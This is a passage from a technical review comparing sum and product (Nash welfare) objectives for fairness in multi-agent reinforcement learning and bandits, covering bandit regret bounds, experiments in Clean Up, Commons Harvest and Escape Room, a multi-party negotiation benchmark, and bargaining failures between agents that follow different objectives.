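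Zhong and colleagues analyse learning from several parties' comparisons, and in their setting too, the sum and the product have the same statistical rate. The learner has to estimate every party's rewards under either objective, and when returns lie in a limited range, multiplying the estimates needn't amplify their errors much more than adding them does.

A different source of exponential growth remains if each agent has its own action. The learner then has to estimate what happens after every joint action, so √A in the bound becomes √(A^n). With five actions per agent and seven agents, this factor rises from about 2.2 to 280. The same growth applies to maximising the sum if the learner treats joint actions as unrelated, because it comes from the number of joint actions.

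### Fairness over a whole run

All these measures apply to each round separately, so a learner that alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a product of zero in every round. Mandal and Gan also analyse regret on each agent's total over the whole run, which improves their bound for the minimum by a factor of H, but they give no such result for the product.

"Nash regret" combines the benefits to people in different rounds, so it is not a measure of this kind, despite its name. In *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Barman, Khan and colleagues (2023) consider a trial that gives a new patient one of k drugs in each round. They measure the gap between the best drug's expected benefit and the geometric mean of the T patients' expected benefits. This gap is an average loss, so it can shrink as T grows.

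If a learner is certain to give even one patient a drug with no benefit, the geometric mean is zero. If it picks among ten drugs at random, every patient can expect at least a tenth of the best drug's benefit. Exploring this way for 1% of the rounds multiplies the geometric mean by at least 0.1^0.01 ≈ 0.977, lowering it by at most 2.3%. Barman and colleagues' algorithm starts by exploring at random, then favours the drugs with the best optimistic estimates. Its average loss, or regret, is at most about √(k log T/T), which is close to the best possible even for the arithmetic mean. In 2026, Sarkar and colleagues improved the guarantees for this kind of regret in linear bandits, where an option's expected reward is a linear function of its known features.

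These fast rates don't carry over to a group of agents with conflicting interests. In the drug trial, the same drug is best for every patient and each patient's expected benefit has an exponent of only 1/T, so one patient's low expected benefit has little effect unless it is extremely close to zero. With ten agents that remain throughout, each agent's exponent is 1/10 in every round.

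## What happened when learning agents were trained or judged on each objective?

The main experiments with deep learning agents, whose policies are neural networks, use three simple games. In each game, the group does better if some agents take actions that earn them no reward.

### Three games

In Clean Up, agents move around a grid with an orchard and a river. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it eats. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and they stop growing once the waste passes a certain level. Cleaning the river earns no points and takes an agent away from the orchard, so each agent earns more by eating while the others clean.

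Commons Harvest has apples but no river. New apples grow only near existing ones, and they grow faster when more are left, so an agent that strips a patch destroys it for everyone. Agents can also fire a beam. In some versions, the shooter loses 1 point for firing and any agent it hits loses 50.

In Escape Room, each agent chooses at every step to stay where it is, pull a lever or go to a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. If at least half of the agents pull in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door gets 10 points. An agent that maximizes only its own points will never pull. With five agents, three have to pull, so the highest possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17.

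### Seven agents in Clean Up

In their work on altruism, Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Clean Up on either the sum or the log form. All seven maximised the same group objective (an altruism weight β of 1), but each had its own neural networks and saw only a small window around itself. By the end of training, the group trained on the log form ate about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for the group trained on the sum.

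The log-form agents each ate about 17 apples. In the other group, only two agents harvested, while the rest cleaned or did nothing. That group's Gini coefficient was near 0.8. With seven agents, the coefficient can't exceed 0.86, its value when one agent eats everything. Two equal harvesters would give 0.71, so the two harvesters probably had very unequal shares.

This doesn't show that the product's best joint policy yields more apples than the sum's. By definition, no joint policy has a larger total than the sum's best one. Since seven agents can eat 120 apples per episode, the sum learner failed to find a policy that its own objective would have rated about three times as high. (Learners maximise discounted returns rather than apple counts, but this hardly matters here. With γ = 0.99, 120 apples spread evenly over 100 steps are worth about 76, while 40 apples are worth at most 40, even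 if the agents eat them all in the first step.)

The log-form learner probably fell short of its own optimum too. Xu and colleagues also trained groups with lower altruism weights, and the group with β = 0.7 ate the most apples. The group with β = 1, the only one whose agents all maximised the full log form, ate the fewest apples and had the lowest equality. Eating more apples and dividing them more evenly will almost always raise the log form, so partly selfish agents seem to have done better on the group objective than agents trained to maximise it.

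Xu and colleagues explain that the sum learner got stuck because each agent's learning signal includes everyone's apples, most of which have little to do with what that agent just did. The agents then settle into specialised roles. The log form divides each agent's advantage by its expected return. They argue that this reduces the weight of other agents' rewards and encourages exploration when an imbalance appears.

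The first half of this explanation is more convincing than the second. The log form divides an agent's own term as well, so when all returns are equal, the other agents' rewards have the same relative weight as under the sum. The relative weights change only when returns differ. Suppose a cleaner expects 1 apple and a harvester expects 20. An extra apple for the cleaner then counts 20 times as much as one for the harvester, in both agents' updates. This gives the cleaner a strong incentive to try harvesting and the harvester a strong incentive to try cleaning. The sum doesn't discourage the roles in this way, because an extra apple counts the same whichever agent gets it.

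The experiment has several limitations. Xu and colleagues kept episodes to 100 steps so that an agent's starting position would matter, and training lasted 300,000 steps. They don't say how many independent training runs they did, and the shaded bands on their graphs show the range within a moving window rather than the spread between runs. They note that apples grew back too fast for seven agents to create real scarcity, and they suggest repeating the comparison with a more recent algorithm for the sum.

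### A stronger baseline for the sum

Xu and colleagues published an α-fair framework in June 2026 and compared its fair learners with sum baselines. Both update the agents one at a time. They ran the experiments in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, with 500-step episodes and α set to 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

In Clean Up, a higher α led to a more equal division, but the fair learners had only a minimal advantage in total apples. In Commons Harvest, the fair learners ate slightly more apples than the sum learners and divided them more equally. The sum learners also solved both dilemmas. Every algorithm settled at about 200 cleaning actions per episode in Clean Up and kept apples on the map until the end of the episode in Commons Harvest.

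The threefold gap nearly disappeared, which suggests that it had come largely from a weak sum learner. But the episodes were also five times as long, so this isn't a clean test.

The instability mentioned earlier appeared at α = 1.5. The PPO-based learner had sudden drops in apples in Clean Up, and in Commons Harvest it broke the pattern of higher α giving more equality, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of tuning the learner. For the other algorithm, they limited each policy change in Clean Up to a tenth of the size they allowed at lower α.

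The experiment also included the log-form learner from the same researchers' earlier work, which has no guarantee of improvement. In Clean Up, it seemed to do better than the new learners, including those with α = 1, which have practically the same objective. Differences between algorithms can therefore be as large as the differences between objectives that the experiment was meant to measure.

### An adjustable fairness utility

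Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, studied pairs of agents. The paper appeared online in July 2026 but has the reference line of a 2022 conference, and its baselines date from that period. Each agent maximises the utility

u = (w_1 R_1^ρ + w_2 R_2^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R_1 and R_2 are the two agents' future returns and the weights w_1 and w_2 add up to 1. This is a weighted power mean of order ρ, so it runs from a weighted sum at ρ = 1 to a weighted product as ρ approaches 0. (The paper says that agents with ρ = 0 ignore inequality, but by its own formula that happens at ρ = 1.)

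In Clean Up, Wei and colleagues used ρ = 0.2 and gave each agent a weight of 0.3 on its own return and 0.7 on the other's. With these values, an agent's utility is 50 if both agents get 50 points, but only 0.24 if it gets 100 and the other gets nothing.

They call the future returns "expected" but calculate them from the rewards that follow each step in an actual episode. The method is therefore closer to the expected log of returns than to the log of expected returns. It also leaves out past rewards, so an agent that ate 200 apples in the first half of an episode counts as no better off in the second half.

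In the main experiment, cleaning was made harder by having it fail half the time, and each method had ten training runs. The agents with the adjustable utility together earned about 310 points per 1,000-step episode, compared with about 180 for a baseline trained on the sum. The average equality scores correspond to splits of about 62 to 38 with the adjustable utility and 97 to 3 with the sum.

In all ten runs, the sum baseline ended with one agent cleaning and the other free-riding. With the adjustable utility, both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs. The agents did about the same amount of cleaning in total under both methods, but they earned about 60% more points per cleaning action when they shared the work. In this version of the game, sharing the work seems to increase the total return as well, so the sum and the product may favour similar behaviour.

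As with the seven agents, the sum baseline must have fallen short of the highest possible sum, since the other pairs earned more. Each run lasted 50,000 episodes, so short training can't be the whole explanation this time.

Wei and colleagues also varied ρ from 1 to −0.2 with the weights fixed. The amount of cleaning didn't change significantly, but apples and work were divided more evenly as ρ fell. This test comes closer to isolating the effect of multiplying instead of adding than the baseline comparison does, although at ρ = 1 each agent still gives the other's return more than twice the weight of its own.

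In Commons Harvest with five agents, values of ρ between 1 and −1 gave no significant difference in performance. Even selfish pairs divided the apples almost equally, so there was little imbalance to correct. The adjustable utility did score about 720 points per episode, compared with 580 for the sum, but this comparison used a single random seed.

### Choosing between trained systems

A designer can also train agents another way and use the sum or the product to choose among the results. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) does this in all three games. Its agents learn with PPO and have preferences about each other's outcomes. Benevolent agents gain when the others do well, and inequity-averse agents lose when they are ahead of or behind the others. Some agents see the others' true rewards, and the rest estimate those rewards from what they themselves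 would have earned in the same situation.

For each system, Mohamed and colleagues averaged each agent's return over many episodes and then calculated the total and a version of Nash welfare,

exp( (1/n) Σ_i log(1 + max(V_i + c, 0)) ) − 1,

where c is 5 in Escape Room and 0 in the other games. The added 1 keeps the logarithm defined when a return is zero, and subtracting 1 at the end puts the result back on the scale of a single agent's return. They chose settings on three training runs, once by the total and once by Nash welfare, and then trained each chosen setting afresh on eight new runs.

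The table gives results for Clean Up with 1,000-step episodes. For each group size, it compares the most productive kind of learner, at the setting selected using total return, with the system selected using Nash welfare.

| Agents | System | Apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Benevolent, sees rewards | 1,010 | 62 | 0 |
| 3 | Benevolent, estimates rewards | 768 | 246 | 173 |
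| 5 | Benevolent, sees rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| 5 | Inequity-averse, estimates rewards | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |
| 7 | Benevolent, sees rewards | 2,609 | 80 | 0 |
| 7 | Benevolent, estimates rewards | 1,953 | 199 | 34 |

In the productive five-agent system, the richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. In the inequity-averse system, each agent ate about a fifth of the apples, and the Nash welfare of 270 was almost equal to the average return. Its total return was about 12% lower than the productive system's (1,353 ± 93 versus 1,530 ± 289), but the difference is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

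Xu and colleagues blamed specialised roles for their sum learner's poor harvest in the earlier experiment with seven agents, but in these results the groups with the most specialised roles gathered the most apples. A division into eaters and cleaners can therefore be efficient, depending on whether the cleaners clean enough, whether the eaters can keep up with the apples, and details such as how often cleaning fails.

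The added 1 has a large effect on the scores of the productive systems. With five agents, the poorest agent got nothing in all eight runs, so the plain geometric mean would be zero, the same as for a group that never ate an apple. The modified measure gives 70, which is much more informative, though it allows a large enough harvest to make up for leaving an agent with nothing.

With seven agents, the system chosen by Nash welfare was quite unequal, with average returns of 426, 409, 383, 352, 285, 64 and 34. An inequity-averse alternative gave every agent between 116 and 178, but its total was only 1,069 and its Nash welfare was 151, compared with 199 for the chosen system. The product was higher for the less equal system because its five best-off agents gained so much.

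Three training runs were sometimes too few to choose a setting reliably. One kind of agent weighs its own outcome against the others'. With the setting that had the best Nash welfare in tuning, these agents gathered an average of 1,710 apples in the new runs, the highest total for five agents. But the poorest agent got nothing, and Nash welfare was 61. The total also had a wide interval of ± 499.

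### When is an agent ahead?

Inequity-averse agents did much better in Clean Up when they estimated the others' rewards and looked ahead than when they saw the true rewards. With true rewards, the five agents ate 964 apples in total, and the poorest got 96.

Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in how the agents judge who is ahead. An agent that has just eaten looks much better off than one that has just cleaned, even though the cleaning will soon produce apples for the cleaner. If the penalty for being ahead is strong enough, agents stop eating. In tuning runs with a strong penalty, agents that saw the true rewards harvested nothing.

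The more successful agents add an estimate of what each agent will earn from its current position. With this look-ahead, inequity-averse agents that estimated the others' rewards harvested roughly twice as much. This is probably because a measure of inequality over recent rewards counts a temporary difference as unfair, much as taking a logarithm at each step penalises turn-taking. The systems also differed in other settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate this mechanism.

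Whether the remedy works depends on what agents can see. When each agent saw only a 15 × 15 window, the inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead earned nothing in Clean Up unless they had a memory, and removing the look-ahead partly restored the harvest. The agents still estimated the others' rewards accurately, but their estimates of how good another agent's position was had probably become unreliable.

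### A high Nash welfare without cooperation

In Commons Harvest, seven benevolent agents that saw each other's rewards gathered 657 apples, but one agent took about 560 of them, and the group's Nash welfare was 6. Selfish agents gathered only 211 apples but divided them evenly, so their Nash welfare was 30. Benevolent agents that estimated each other's rewards gathered 416 apples and had a Nash welfare of 36.

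A control group whose agents ignored each other had the highest Nash welfare in this game, 42. Mohamed and colleagues had only rescaled these agents' own rewards, so a high score is no evidence that agents have learned to care about each other. A high score may still reflect a good outcome, since the control group's poorest agent got 31 apples, more than the average selfish agent got.

Nash welfare can also hide losses, because outside Escape Room it counts every negative return as zero. Losing 500 points is therefore no worse than earning nothing. One benevolent learner that estimated rewards had an average total of −1,604 across its eight runs, because agents lose points when they fire at each other. Its average Nash welfare was 15, higher than that of the group that gathered 657 apples. Such losses are clear from the total, and Mohamed and colleagues advise reading Nash welfare together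 with the total and the lowest return.

### Who pulls the lever?

In Escape Room with five agents, several systems reached the highest possible total of 17. Each time, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode and lost a point each, while the other two got 10 each. Taking turns would give the same sum, because an episode's total doesn't depend on which three agents pull the lever.

Nash welfare does distinguish them, because it uses returns averaged over many episodes. To encourage sharing, Mohamed and colleagues had each agent keep a running estimate of what every agent had earned. An agent that had been ahead of the others got less reward for its own gains. The table compares the results for one kind of agent with no cooperation and perfect turn-taking, two reference cases that no system learned.

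| Behaviour | Total per episode | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pulls | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| The same three always pull | 17 | 6.96 | −1 |
| Learned sharing | 13.08 | 7.50 | 1.27 |
| Perfect turn-taking | 17 | 8.40 | 3.40 |

Fixed roles therefore have a higher sum than the sharing that the agents learned, but lower Nash welfare. The Nash ranking depends on the constant added to each return, which is 6 in this game (c = 5 plus the usual 1). Adding 20 would put the fixed roles ahead. Adding only 1, the penalty for a single pull, would give the fixed roles a product of zero and rank them below doing nothing.

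Sharing cost about a quarter of the highest total because the agents didn't coordinate. Each of the five pulled at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, apparently independently of the others. The chance that exactly three of them pull is then

10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² ≈ 0.18,

which is also how often it happened. If too few pull, the door stays shut and the pullers have paid for nothing. If too many pull, the group pays more than it needs to and fewer agents are at the door.

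Mohamed and colleagues let agents base their actions on how far ahead they had been in past earnings, and separately replaced the agents' private estimates of these with one accurate record for everybody. Neither change recovered the lost quarter. The agents needed a way to agree on who would pull each time, such as a fixed rota or a shared random draw. The timing of the incentive also mattered. When it applied from the start of training, it penalised the first agent to earn anything, and cooperation never formed.

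In Clean Up, the same method brought no reliable improvement. Mohamed and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the five benevolent agents that estimated rewards, and none did well enough in tuning to justify new runs. Cleaning is continuous, so it doesn't divide into turns as naturally as pulling a lever.

### Scoring negotiations

*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* also has to combine several parties' payoffs into one score. The parties make deals in pairs, and each deal commits them to actions they can't take back. These commitments advance goals that some parties value and others oppose, and payoffs arrive only at the end. The payoff from some goals grows as commitments accumulate, while other goals yield nothing until every required commitment is in place.

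The benchmark's main score for negotiation methods is the sum of how much each party gains compared with a game in which nobody negotiates. No method scored highest in every type of game.

A deal between two parties can also harm a third that had no part in it. Gains of (6, 6, −4) and (3, 3, 2) both add up to 8, so they get the same score, even though the first leaves the third party worse off than it would have been without any negotiation. A designer who wants negotiation to benefit everyone would also need to look at each party's payoff.

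### Agents that follow different objectives

So far, all the agents in a group have had the same objective or the same kind of preference, but agents built by different developers may not. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem. It observed that researchers usually study cooperation in games with one cooperative outcome that everyone can accept. A bargaining problem has several such outcomes, and the agents prefer different ones.

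Some of the agents played a version of tit-for-tat, using a welfare function to decide what counted as cooperation. They cooperated as long as their partner did and retaliated otherwise. Two such agents can cooperate well if they have the same welfare function. If different outcomes maximize their welfare functions, each may treat the other's attempt to cooperate as a defection and retaliate.

The shared machine shows how this could happen. The sum is highest when agent 1 has every slot, and the product is highest when the slots are split equally. Suppose agent 1 follows the sum, agent 2 follows the product, and each responds to a violation of its preferred allocation by trying to take the machine in every slot. Using the earlier figures for such a scramble, the returns are (1.5, 0.1). The equal split gives (1.5, 0.5), which has both a higher sum and a higher product, so a disagreement over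 which objective to use can produce an outcome that is worse under both.

Stastny and colleagues proposed agents that can switch between several standards, and these cooperated significantly more often. If agent 1 were also willing to accept the equal split, the scramble would end. But this flexibility can be exploited, because it gives an agent's partner a reason to hold out for the standard that suits the partner best. An agent that accepts only one standard is harder to exploit but more often fails to cooperate. They concluded that some bargaining failures remain because of this trade-off.

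Agents can also want the same thing but value it differently. Mohamed and colleagues tested a version of Clean Up in which two of the five agents got 2 points per apple instead of 1. An agent that estimates the others' rewards from its own can't detect this difference. For a fixed number of apples, the sum of the points would be largest if the two agents that get 2 points ate them all, and the product would be largest if all five agents ate the same number.

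In the experiment, the high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and ended up with about twice the return. This resembles the division that maximizes the product of returns, but none of the agents had been trained on the product. Agents that could see the true values behaved in much the same way, so the result probably arose because the agents did not respond to the difference in value, rather than because they agreed on a fair division.
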